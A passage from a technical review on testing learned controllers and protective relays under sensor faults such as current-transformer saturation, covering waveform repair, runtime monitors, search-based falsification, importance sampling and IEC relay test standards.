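4. The fitted formula supplies the current for the saturated stretches, and the relay uses the repaired waveform.

The learned part only decides which samples to trust. Older software often detects saturation by looking for sudden changes in the waveform that exceed a threshold. With a low threshold, the software mistakes noise for saturation, and with a high one, it misses mild saturation.

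In the laboratory test described in the last section, the differential relay algorithm tripped wrongly in 23 of 60 external faults without the correction and in none with it. However, the relay should not trip for any of these faults. Software that copied the current from the other end of the line would also have prevented every wrong trip, but the relay would then never trip for a fault on its own line. A test of the correction therefore also needs internal faults with a saturated sensor. The sample of external faults is also small: if the 23 cases were independent, zero failures among them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12% in such cases, at 95% confidence.

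The correction can also fail if the network recognises saturation too late. The idealised relay from the last section, whose second sensor reads zero after the first 90° of each half-cycle, shows how much this matters. Suppose the network trusts the signal up to an angle $\varphi$, and the software fits a sine wave without an offset by minimising

$$\int_0^{\varphi}\big[m(\theta) - a\sin\theta - b\cos\theta\big]^2\,d\theta$$

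where $m(\theta)$ is the measured current. At 50 Hz, 1 ms is 18°.

| Network stops trusting the signal | Magnitude | Phase lead | Ratio of differential to restraint current | Relay with a 50% slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.00 | 0° | 0 | Holds |
| 0.5 ms late | 0.76 | 13° | 0.35 | Holds |
| 1 ms late | 0.67 | 25° | 0.59 | Trips wrongly |
| No correction | 0.59 | 32° | 0.74 | Trips wrongly |

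A delay of 1 ms removes most of the benefit, even though the network labels 90% of the samples correctly. A real core's output falls less abruptly, so the effect would probably be smaller. Stopping 1 ms too early would do no harm here, because any stretch of a pure sine wave determines the rest. A tester should therefore count the two kinds of labelling error separately.

The formula can also fail if an external fault spreads to the protected line halfway through the window, because the samples then come from two different currents and a single sine wave cannot fit both. The correction also adds about 3 ms of computing time, and Yang and colleagues say that the processors in existing relays are too slow to run it.

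*Supervised machine learning-assisted current transformer waveform reconstruction* (Tajdinian, Behdani and Popov, 2025) combines a different learned method with a phasor calculation that tolerates the decaying offset. It reports high accuracy in tests on simulations and field measurements.

### Finding a fault inside an inrush current

A similar method can replace a safeguard that sometimes delays a necessary trip. When a power transformer is switched on, its iron core can saturate and draw a large magnetising current, called inrush. The current enters the transformer but does not leave it, so it looks like an internal fault to a differential relay. Conventional relays often block the trip while the current has a strong component at twice the mains frequency, which is typical of inrush. If the transformer also has a small internal fault, the relay stays blocked while the fault does damage.

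*A Data-Aided Power Transformer Differential Protection without Inrush Blocking Module* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the inrush blocking module. The transformer core saturates for only part of each cycle. Inrush current is almost zero for the rest, so any large current during that time must come from a fault. A neural network marks this unsaturated part, and the software fits a sine wave with a decaying offset to it. The relay then bases its decision on the fitted sine wave.

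Lin and colleagues generated 8,600 cases from one simulated 160 MVA transformer, varying conditions such as the switching moment, the remanence and the fault. They used 70% of the cases for training. They ran further tests on 2,791 cases from a different simulated transformer model and 223 laboratory recordings from a 6 kVA transformer bank with short-circuited turns. The laboratory setup measured current with Hall sensors, which respond directly to the magnetic field, so only the simulations covered inrush combined with a saturated current transformer.

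In one laboratory case, with 4.54% of a winding's turns short-circuited, the conventional relay took 0.22 seconds to trip and the new method took 0.03 seconds. With 2.27% of the turns short-circuited, the conventional relay was still blocked after 0.3 seconds, while the new method again tripped within 0.03 seconds. The new method did not trip in any of the four cases without a fault, while the conventional relay tripped falsely in one of them, which had excessive voltage.

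These are individual examples, and Lin and colleagues give no rate of false or missed trips for the 223 recordings. They do report that, across the simulated and laboratory data, 90.12% of the samples the network marked as usable really were, so about a tenth of the samples used for the fit contained inrush. The effect on the trip decision depends on where in the cycle those samples fall and how large they are. In a conventional relay, the block could still prevent a false trip if the current estimate were wrong. Without the block, a labelling error can lead directly to a trip, so the method needs to be tested on many healthy transformers as they are switched on.

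Of the four types of network that Lin and colleagues compared, a recurrent network had the lowest error on the simulated test data but the highest on the laboratory recordings. Their method took 8.7 ms per calculation on a desktop computer (the conventional one took about 1 ms), so they updated its window every 10 ms instead of every 2 ms.

### Training on distorted data

Designers can also leave the signal alone and train the controller on distorted examples, which can be essential. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a controller trained without noise or random variation survived 95% of runs in a simulation that also had neither, compared with 91% and 94% for two controllers trained with them. The real robot, however, fell over immediately when run by controllers trained without the random variation, because of strong vibrations.

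But the benefit may not extend to distortions absent from training. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested them on images with snow or rain at five levels of severity. They trained one network on clean images only, another also on images altered with AugMix, a standard method that mixes generic image changes, and others also on images from a generator trained to produce realistic bad weather.

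| Training data | Accuracy in the most severe rain |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| Clean images and AugMix | 29.7% |
| Clean images and generated weather, severe | 59.2% to 62.8% |
| Clean images and generated weather, milder | Up to 70.2% |

Training on generic distortions made the network much worse in severe rain than training on clean data did. It was also badly overconfident, with an average gap of 54.6 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out the part of the original AugMix method that rewards consistent answers, so the full method might have done better. Training on generated weather helped, but designers can only use this approach for distortions they already know about. Training on more severe weather was not always better, since the network that did best in severe rain had trained on the milder version.

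Training on one distortion can help with others, but designers cannot assume that it will. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports that a training schedule with blurred images reduced errors on most other distortions, including noise, snow and frost, which the networks had not seen in training. The schedule slightly increased the error on clean images.

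Robot control shows more clearly why the type of distortion matters. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation with random errors in the measured positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Performance stayed above 60% when the random error rose to 3 cm. But with a large constant offset, the controller did worse at assembling a syringe than one with no camera. Averaging nine independent readings cuts a random error of 3 cm to 1 cm but leaves a constant error of 3 cm unchanged, so learning to smooth out noise does not teach a controller to handle bias.

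Many robustness tests would miss this because they only use a stronger version of the distortion the model trained on. For example, *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) trained a detector for aircraft power systems with added noise, then tested it with stronger noise of the same kind. The detector was 86.55% accurate at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels, where the noise has more than half the power of the signal. This is a good result for noise, but it does not show how the detector would respond to a saturated sensor.

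Even training on the right types of fault does not guarantee better performance under each of them. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained a controller for simulated walking robots on random faults of the same range of severity as in the test. It did better on average than a controller trained without faults, but worse under some faults. The faults were in the motors and the physics rather than in the sensors.

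How much accuracy a controller loses on clean inputs depends partly on how heavily its training inputs were distorted. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the level of corruption in both the training and test data, and found that accuracy was highest when the two levels were about equal. By that result, a controller trained mostly on severely distorted inputs loses some accuracy in ordinary operation. A test of a controller trained on distorted inputs should include clean inputs, the distortions used in training and at least one kind of distortion that the designers kept out of training.

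### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

Designers add a runtime monitor on the assumption that the learned controller will sometimes be wrong. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler controller when the system approaches a dangerous state. The simpler controller can stop the system or keep it stable.

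Nesti and colleagues built the design for a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, the monitor uses an estimate of the states from which the simple controller can still recover, and it has to switch to that controller before the pendulum leaves them. The researchers report that the design prevented failures of the learned controller in both systems. They also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable, as can the delay between the parts. Tests therefore have to cover switching in both directions.

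A cautious monitor can also cause problems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier monitor for self-driving cars that can only respond with a full stop, so it can delay the car even when the learned system is right. A protective relay has no response that is always safe. Blocking a trip may let a real fault continue, and forcing one may disconnect a healthy line.

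The most serious weakness arises when the monitor and the controller read the same measurement. In the earlier lane example without a delay, a camera that read 1.2 m too far to the right would make the car settle 1.2 m left of the centre. A monitor designed to intervene when the car is more than 1 m off centre would read zero from the same camera and do nothing. Even if it handed control to a simple controller using the same camera, the car would stay in the same place.

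Shared errors also make the usual multiplication of failure rates far too optimistic. Suppose the learned controller acts dangerously in 1% of events and the monitor misses 1% of those actions. If the two fail independently, 0.01% of events end badly. But if a tenth of the dangerous actions come from a distorted measurement that also blinds the monitor, the rate is

$$0.1\% + 0.9\% \times 1\% = 0.109\%$$

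which is about eleven times higher.

Bansal and colleagues point out that using different algorithms or sensors reduces such shared failures. The earlier monitor for self-driving cars uses a conventional algorithm on laser measurements, and its designers derived the minimum obstacle height that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect at each distance. That guarantee depends on the laser sensor working as specified. Safety standards normally exclude learned outputs from the monitor so that their errors cannot spread into it. Bansal and colleagues allow some learned outputs, such as lane positions, under stated conditions. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that designers must also examine shared power supplies, processors, communication and timing.

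Adding sensors helps only if enough of them stay correct. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a precise condition for a linear system without measurement noise. If any $q$ measurement channels may be wrong, the monitor must be able to determine the safety-relevant quantity after any $2q$ channels are removed.

If two sensors read 100 and 60, a monitor that compares them cannot identify which is wrong. Adding a third sensor that reads 100 identifies the 60 as wrong, provided that at most one sensor is wrong. Identifying two wrong sensors would require five in total if each measured the quantity directly, though a good model of the system can reduce that number. A three-phase fault can saturate several current transformers at once, so designers should not assume that only one channel will be wrong.

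If the condition does not hold, the monitor can still hand over whenever its measurements are consistent with a dangerous state. Al-Eryani shows that this preserves safety when there is no noise, but it causes some unnecessary handovers.

### Correcting what a camera system reports

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply a similar idea to the controller's input. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states in a driving simulator, in varied weather, and used them to train a network that maps a perceived state to a set of possible true states. As the car drives, the software passes the riskiest state in that set to the controller. For example, if the camera system estimates that a car is 30 m ahead but the set runs from 18 to 33 m, the controller receives 18 m.

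Their proof of safety needs three assumptions:

- The controller would be safe if perception were perfect.
- The set always contains the true state.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The third assumption is plausible for braking but harder to meet for steering. If the set includes positions on both sides of the lane, the riskiest one might be far to the left while the car is actually on the right. Steering right to correct for the riskiest position would then take the car off the road.

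Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three conventional controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with learned perception the car left its lane or hit the car in front in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set, which breaks the second assumption. In a separate check on new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

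The results also differed between controllers. The correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, in 12 with another and in only 6 with the third, on the same roads and in the same weather. All three controllers had passed every scenario with perfect perception, so testing them on their own would not have revealed this difference, and neither would the 91.2% figure for the correction. Tests therefore have to cover the sensor, the remedy and the controller working together.

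## Which test designs find these defects?

The most direct design is to run the same event several times, changing only one thing between runs, so that any change in the controller's decision has a known cause. When there are too many combinations to try, a search algorithm can look for those that bring the controller closest to failure. Each design misses some defects, so testers need more than one.

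### Three runs of one event

The tester runs each event with the true state, with the clean signal and with the distorted signal. For example, a relay might use a learned model to estimate the distance to a fault and trip at once only for faults in the first 80% of the line. With invented figures for a fault at 85%, the three runs could give:

| Input | Distance that reaches the trip logic | Decision |
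|---|---|---|
| True state | 85% | Holds |
| Clean signal | 83% | Holds |
| Distorted signal | 75% | Trips wrongly |

Here the model's own error is 2 percentage points and the measurement chain adds another 8. If the relay had also tripped on the true state, the trip logic would be wrong. If it had tripped on the clean signal but not on the true state, either the model would be wrong or even a perfect sensor in that position would not provide enough information.

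If the relay trips wrongly only on the distorted signal, as in this example, retraining the model on distorted data helps show whether the distortion removed information the model needed or the model is brittle. If a conventional controller succeeds on the same signal, the signal still contained the necessary information.

Some networks turn waveforms directly into a trip command, so the tester has nowhere to insert the true state. For these networks, the tester takes the correct decision from the simulation's record and compares only the clean and distorted runs.

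Everything else must be identical between runs. In the building simulation described earlier, Saad Saoud made the reference controller wait one 15-minute step before acting, like the others, so its only advantage was access to the true carbon dioxide level. He left missing readings marked as missing, because replacing them with zeros would have tested a different fault.

A run without the fault also keeps testers from blaming a sensor for a failure that would have happened anyway. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* that earlier work on camera faults did not make this check. They tested Baidu Apollo, driving software that uses learned models to interpret camera images and laser scans, and inserted faults only into scenarios that Apollo had completed safely without them.

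Paired runs can test a remedy too. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a collision-warning monitor by repeating 85 simulated crashes with full braking from the moment of the alarm and everything else unchanged. The braking prevented 82 of the crashes.

In a closed loop, the tester should record when the actions in two runs first differ, as well as how the runs end. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that an action can make a failure inevitable many steps before the failure occurs. A car may already be going too fast to stop when it first gets close to an obstacle, so the last few steps before the crash may not contain the mistake.

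### Adding distortions stage by stage

To find which part of the measurement chain causes a failure, the tester can start with a clean signal and add the errors of one stage at a time, first the current transformer, then the filter, then the converter and so on. When the decision changes, earlier stages may also have contributed. Suppose a relay tolerates 10 units of error, and the transformer adds 7 and the filter 4. The relay fails when the tester adds the filter's error, but the transformer contributed more. The tester should therefore also start with the complete chain and remove the errors of one stage at a time. In this example, removing either stage's error prevents the failure.

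### Sweeping severity and timing

A severity sweep repeats the same event while steadily increasing one distortion, to find the level at which the controller's decision changes. This is more useful than a pass or fail at one level because engineers can compare it with the level of distortion the real sensor might produce.

The tester needs to cover the whole plausible range of errors, because the worst case can be in the middle. For example, a car's monitor might reject a distance reading that is wrong by 5 m but accept one that is wrong by 2 m. The car would then be safe with the larger error and unsafe with the smaller one. A tester who tried only errors of 0 m and 5 m would miss the unsafe case.

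The level of distortion that causes a failure also depends on what the controller is doing. *FaultGene* (2026) reports that when camera frames were dropped, driving software was comparatively robust when following another vehicle, moderately affected when steering through a large curve, and most sensitive when overtaking. A sweep that covered only vehicle following would have made the software look much more tolerant of dropped frames than it was.

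A timing sweep moves the event relative to the controller's clock. In the grid benchmark that Oelhaf and colleagues use, a new window starts every 5 ms, or 32 samples, so the tester can cover every alignment by starting the same fault at each of 32 successive samples. Their test data contained only three of these alignments.

The tester should also vary when the distortion occurs relative to the event. The A330 failure on Qantas flight 72 required a second spike at the instant a 1.2-second hold ended. A 0.4-second spike covers that instant only if it starts within the preceding 0.4 seconds, so a sweep in half-second steps could have missed the defect. For single-sample spikes at 25 samples a second, the sweep would need 40 ms steps.

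Tests can reveal more when they introduce faults at deliberately chosen moments rather than at random. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), researchers corrupted the stored numbers of a driving network in a closed-loop simulation. With every method they tried, timing the corruption to suit the driving situation caused more hazards and accidents than random timing. The study used memory faults rather than sensor faults, but a distorted measurement can also matter more at some moments than others.

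Varying one distortion at a time misses failures that occur only when two are combined. *Dual Stress* therefore tests its monitor with late measurements, noise and dropped measurements separately, and then with all three together.

### Harmless events, new distortions and a conventional controller

A test set with only dangerous events can't reveal unnecessary actions. A relay's test set should also include line and capacitor switching, the inrush current of a newly energised transformer, and faults that another relay should clear. The tester should distort these signals as well, since a harmless surge can look like a fault after the current transformer saturates.

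As the last section advised, designers should keep some types of distortion out of training. They should not use those types to tune thresholds or filters either. If a designer trains a relay on noise and clipping, for example, the tester could reserve saturation with a phase shift and timing errors for the test. Once the designer has used the results to improve the relay, those distortions are no longer unseen, so the next test needs different ones.

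Testers should run a conventional controller on the same cases. If both controllers fail, the case may be too hard for any controller with those sensors. If only the learned one fails, replacing the conventional controller with it would add a new danger. The comparison is fair only if both controllers have the same information and time to decide. It can't show that either controller is safe enough, because both may fail too often.

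### How many combinations, and how many runs?

Suppose a tester of a learned relay wants to vary five conditions:

- The fault is inside or outside the relay's zone (2 settings).
- It begins at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° of the voltage cycle (4).
- The direct-current offset decays with a time constant of 16, 48 or 95 ms (3).
- The current transformer starts with no residual magnetism, or with 60% of its maximum flux in either direction (3).
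- The burden on the transformer is low or high (2).

These give 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. Running each one once would reveal any combination in which the relay always fails, but could miss one in which it fails only sometimes. By the formula applied earlier to 10,000 clean tests, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure ($\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, rounded up). Showing this for every combination would take 43,056 runs. *FaultGene* assumes 12 minutes per run for driving tests on real hardware, including setup, so 43,056 runs would take almost a year of continuous testing. A relay test could be much shorter, but this many runs would still be easier to do in software.

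The 299 runs also have to differ. If the simulation is deterministic, repeating one combination gives the same result and adds no evidence. The tester has to vary other conditions, such as the load and the fault's resistance and exact position, as they would vary in service. Adding new noise to one simulated fault 299 times would show only how the relay performs with noise on that fault. Oelhaf and colleagues ask researchers to state where the variation in their results comes from, because variation between faults and variation between noise samples are not interchangeable.

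Even 43,056 runs without a failure would not prove that all 144 failure rates are below 1%. If every rate were exactly 1%, about seven combinations would still pass all 299 of their runs by chance. To be 95% confident that all 144 rates are below 1%, testers would need up to 793 runs per combination.

Spreading 299 runs over all the combinations takes far less testing, but supports only a claim about the average failure rate. A relay that always failed in one of the 144 combinations and never in the others would have an average failure rate of 0.7%, so a claim that the rate is below 1% would be true even though the relay had a serious defect.

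A compromise is to test each combination only enough to detect a large failure rate. Nine runs per combination are usually enough to detect a failure rate of 30%, as in the earlier example, so covering every combination would take 1,296 runs.

### Testing every pair of settings

Pairwise testing reduces the number of combinations by requiring only that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. It needs at least 4 × 3 = 12 runs here, because each of the four starting angles has to occur with each of the three decay times. The following 12 are enough. Each cell gives the residual magnetism, the burden and whether the fault is inside or outside the zone:

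| Fault begins at | Decay 16 ms | Decay 48 ms | Decay 95 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +60%, low, inside | None, high, inside | −60%, low, outside |
| 90° | −60%, high, outside | +60%, low, inside | None, high, inside |
| 180° | None, high, inside | −60%, low, outside | +60%, high, outside |
| 270° | +60%, high, outside | None, low, outside | −60%, low, inside |

These runs would find any defect that always causes a failure when one or two particular settings occur, but they can miss a defect that requires three. Suppose the learned relay decides wrongly if the current transformer saturates before a 20 ms window has filled with fault data. The transformer in the earlier example has a core that can carry 8 times the flux of a symmetrical fault current at the high burden and 16 times at the low one.

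The offset is largest at 0°. For the high burden and a decay time of 48 ms, the earlier calculation gave about 30 ms to saturation without residual magnetism, which is enough time for the relay to decide. With 60% residual magnetism in the same direction as the offset, it gave roughly 10 ms, so the relay fails. With the low burden, the relay has about 30 ms before saturation even with that magnetism. At 90° there is no offset, and the core does not saturate.

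The relay therefore fails only when offset, residual magnetism in the matching direction and a high burden occur together. At 180° the offset has the opposite sign, so the matching magnetism is −60%. The same pattern holds for the other two decay times, so the relay fails in 12 of the 144 combinations, or 8%. It passes all 12 runs in the table.

A different set of 12 runs might include one of the failing combinations, but angle, magnetism and burden have 24 combinations of settings, so any 12 runs miss at least half of them. Covering every combination of settings for any three conditions takes at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. Engineers who already know that three conditions interact, as they do here, should test all the combinations of those three and use pairwise selection for the rest.

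### Searching for failures

Testing combinations of conditions works when there are only a few conditions with a few settings each. But a sensor error that can change at every moment has too many possible patterns to list. Search-based testing, also called falsification, instead uses the result of each run to choose the next one.

The tester first defines a safety margin, a number that shrinks as a run gets closer to failure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls it robustness and treats a negative value as a violation. For a car that must stay at least 1 m from everything else, the margin could be

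$$m(x) = \min_t \, d_x(t) - 1$$

where $x$ is the pattern of sensor errors and $d_x(t)$ is the distance in metres to the nearest object at time $t$. The algorithm looks for the $x$ that makes $m(x)$ as small as possible. A near miss of 1.2 m and a clear pass at 20 m both count as passes, but the margin tells the algorithm that the near miss is the better place to continue.

Tian and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and random change. For each sensor fault and traffic scenario, it works as follows:

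1. Run the scenario without the fault, and continue only if the car is safe.
2. Create four versions of the fault with random settings, such as the length, angle and transparency of rain streaks on a lens.
3. Run the scenario with each version. Score it by how much it shortens the time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
4. Keep the best versions, mix their settings and change some at random to produce new ones.
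5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the best four have stayed the same for three generations.

They applied this to 16 camera faults and eight lidar (laser scanner) faults, with 100 scenarios for each. They found fewer safety violations when they replaced the search with the same number of randomly chosen settings.

Misaligning the lidar caused an average of 95 violations, compared with 0.6 for the camera. Violations include collisions, running a red light, blocking another road user and failing to arrive. On a real car, with cardboard boxes as the other road users, the researchers reproduced an average of 60 to 92% of the simulated violations they tried, depending on the fault.

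A search for harmful errors needs limits, or it will find failures that no real sensor could cause. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose errors in what simulated learned drivers perceive about each other. They capped the size of each error, partly because a real system could easily detect larger ones. They also argue that most random errors have too little effect to expose critical weaknesses.

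### How many more failures does a search find?

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's planning software, which selects paths by rules and is not learned. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise changes the car's perceived position. At a distance of 50 m, the noise along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m.

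One of their two search methods was adaptive stress testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an earlier use of it, to find likely paths to a mid-air collision in tests of a prototype aircraft system. An adversary learns by reinforcement to choose the noise at each step. If $p(a_t)$ is the probability density of the noise $a_t$ and $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance between the vehicles, its total reward is

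$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they collide} \\ \alpha + c\,d_{\min} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

The first term favours likely noise, and the second penalises runs that end safely. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generator of noise patterns. It repeatedly keeps the 30% of patterns that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the generator on them.

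Two other experiments compared search-based testing with random testing on learned systems. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) altered the images that a robot's vision models received. *DreamTest* (2026) tested learned agents in three simulations, but it varied the environment's settings rather than the sensors. To save simulator time, it searches with learned models that predict which settings will cause a failure, then checks 50 of those settings in the simulator.

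| System under test | Failures with search | Failures with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Truck planner, adaptive stress testing | 94.6% of 300 runs | None in 2,000 runs |
| Truck planner, diffusion-based sampling | 3.1% of 300 runs | None in 2,000 runs |
| Vision model of a laptop-refurbishing robot | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Learned agents in three simulations | 12.2 to 21.5 new failures per 50 runs | Fewer than one in two simulations, at most four in the third |

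The truck figures exclude 1,000 training runs for each search method. Including them does not change the conclusion, because both methods also found collisions during training.

*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports a similar gap for simulated computing hardware. For each of 120 models, a search found a device within specified tolerances that produced a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices. For some models, though, redrawing the other random hardware errors 20 times changed the error about as much as the search had. A tester should therefore rerun each failing test with new random values before treating the failure as a stable defect.

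### What a search misses

A search may find nothing because the search itself is poor, even when the controller has defects. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing, 96% of runs ended in a collision at one learning rate, but only 3% did at a rate about three times higher. *DreamTest* found that no search algorithm was best in all three simulations. Testers can check a search by planting a known defect in the controller and seeing whether the search finds it.

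A search can also find the same defect repeatedly. Adaptive stress testing caused about 284 collisions in 300 runs, but when Warner and colleagues grouped the noise patterns from 300 of its failures, they found only three main types. The diffusion method caused fewer collisions, but they were more varied, and the noise that caused them was much more likely.

The controller does not cause every failure. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Repeating those runs with the other car's true position as input would show whether the noise had made the collisions unavoidable or the car had cut in too close for any truck to stop.

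The result also depends on the noise model. Warner and colleagues' model treats the noise at each step as independent, so it gives a lasting bias almost no probability. Under such a model, a constant error of two standard deviations over 100 steps is about $e^{150}$ times less likely than typical noise. But a misaligned sensor produces this kind of error, so the search needs to cover bias separately.

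### Estimating how often rare failures happen

A search algorithm chooses inputs because they are dangerous, not because they are common, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in service. In the truck tests, 94.6% of adaptive stress testing runs ended in a collision, while the 2,000 random runs showed with 95% confidence that the collision rate under the same noise model was below about 0.15%. The search percentage also depends on the algorithm's settings, and it ranged from 45% to 96% when only the penalty $\alpha$ was changed.

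A search can also misrepresent which failures are most common. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated collisions found by one search method with the true distribution from random sampling. The search found too many of one fairly rare type and too few of two others.

Plain random sampling estimates the failure rate but can take far too long. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that estimating a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ in one simulation took 2 billion runs and 520 days of sampling time.

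Weighted sampling, or importance sampling, is a compromise. The tester draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in service, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the earlier invented example, 2% of real faults saturate the sensor and the detector misses 30% of those. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 faults, of which 500 saturate the sensor, and the detector misses 150 of them and no others. The raw failure rate is 15%. Each missed fault has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is 150 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.6%, which matches the rate in service.

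If the detector never fails on other faults, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.04 percentage points. Plain sampling would have a standard error of 0.24 percentage points with 1,000 runs, and would need about 35,000 runs to match the weighted test.

The weighted estimate can look more certain than it is. A single missed fault without saturation would have a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and would raise the estimate from 0.6% to about 0.8%. The 500 faults without saturation can't rule out such failures at rates below about 0.6%. If the test left out a type of fault, failures of that type would never appear in the estimate, however many runs the tester added.

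*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that reweighting gives an unbiased estimate but that choosing a good sampling distribution can be difficult. The tester also has to know how often the dangerous inputs occur in practice. If 4% of faults saturated the sensor instead of 2%, the true failure rate would be 1.2%, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

### Proofs, and testing again after a repair

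Test runs cannot prove that a controller never fails. Kresse and colleagues instead attempt a proof with reachability analysis, the same kind of range calculation that Estornell and colleagues applied to camera images. If the proof fails, the controller may still be safe. Searching for failures is then useful, because a single real failure shows that the controller is unsafe.

After a failure, designers often retrain the controller. Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining changes its behaviour everywhere and can introduce new failures. Their method changes only the actions that lead to the unsafe states and then repeats the proof, but it works only for controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells. For other learned controllers, the tester has to repeat every test after each retraining, including those the old version passed.

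## What do standards and regulators require?

International standards for protective relays include transient tests and cover sensor saturation, but they are recommendations and partly assume a conventional relay. In North America, a binding rule requires solar and wind plants to stay connected through disturbances, whatever kind of controller they use. Guidance for cars and aircraft addresses learned systems directly but mostly lets the developer set the numerical limits.

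### Transient tests for relays

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a separate standard for each relay function. Its *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2014) covers distance relays. A later part of the series, *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2021), covers differential relays for motors, generators and transformers, but not for power lines.

Both standards include steady-state tests and dynamic tests that use simulated faults. The dynamic tests for distance relays cover harmonics, off-nominal mains frequency and the errors of capacitive voltage transformers, which are sensors whose output can take two cycles to settle after a fault. The dynamic tests for differential relays include external faults, internal faults that follow an external one, and the inrush current of a newly energised transformer.

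In *Dynamic Testing of Distance Protection According to IEC 60255-121 Standard*, Mahendra and Popov (2022) ran the distance tests on two conventional relays from different manufacturers. According to Mahendra's slides of the same title, the main series had 448 cases, each repeated four times. The cases varied in line length, source strength, fault type, fault position, and fault inception angle (the point in the voltage cycle at which the fault begins).

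The tests revealed weaknesses that testing with a steady 50 Hz signal would have missed. With a weak source, the voltage transformer's errors delayed one relay by an average of 6.9 ms and the other by 14.1 ms. When the mains frequency was 49 Hz, one relay tripped for faults just outside its zone. In another 88 faults with electrical resistance, one relay failed to trip 17 times and the other 5 times.

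The inception angles were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. That range makes sense for a conventional distance relay. A fault that starts half a cycle later produces the same voltages and currents with their signs reversed, and the signs cancel when the relay divides one phasor by the other. A neural network doesn't have this symmetry built in, so it could recognise a fault at 0° but miss the same fault at 180°, and these tests would not reveal it.

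### How the relay standards treat saturation

Both standards include requirements for the current transformers that feed the relay, rather than treating saturation only as another distortion to test the relay against. Mahendra and Popov did not saturate a current transformer in their tests.

In IEC standards, anyone claiming compliance must follow the normative text, while informative text only gives guidance. The standard for differential protection puts its requirements for current transformers in a normative annex, which includes levels of residual magnetism. Its example test procedures, with one or two saturated transformers, are in an informative annex. The standard for distance protection also puts its guide to such tests in an informative annex.

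Chowdhury and colleagues show how a manufacturer can derive a transformer requirement from tests of a relay. They simulated external faults starting at any point in the voltage cycle, with X/R ratios of up to 100, and fed a conventional differential algorithm from progressively smaller current transformers. The smallest one that worked gave a sizing factor $K_{td}$. The voltage that a transformer in service must be able to supply is then

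$$E = K_{td} \times \frac{1}{1-r} \times I_s\,(R_{ct}+R_b)$$

where $I_s$ is the steady fault current on the relay's side, $R_{ct}$ and $R_b$ are the resistances of the winding and the burden, and $r$ is the share of the core's flux capacity that residual magnetism takes up.

For example, a current of 25 A through a total of 2 ohms needs 50 V without any offset. Avoiding saturation altogether at an X/R ratio of 50 would take 51 times as much, or 2,550 V. The algorithm that Chowdhury and colleagues tested tolerated enough saturation that its $K_{td}$ was only 1.8, so it would need 90 V. If residual magnetism took up 80% of the core's capacity, that 90 V would rise to 450 V.

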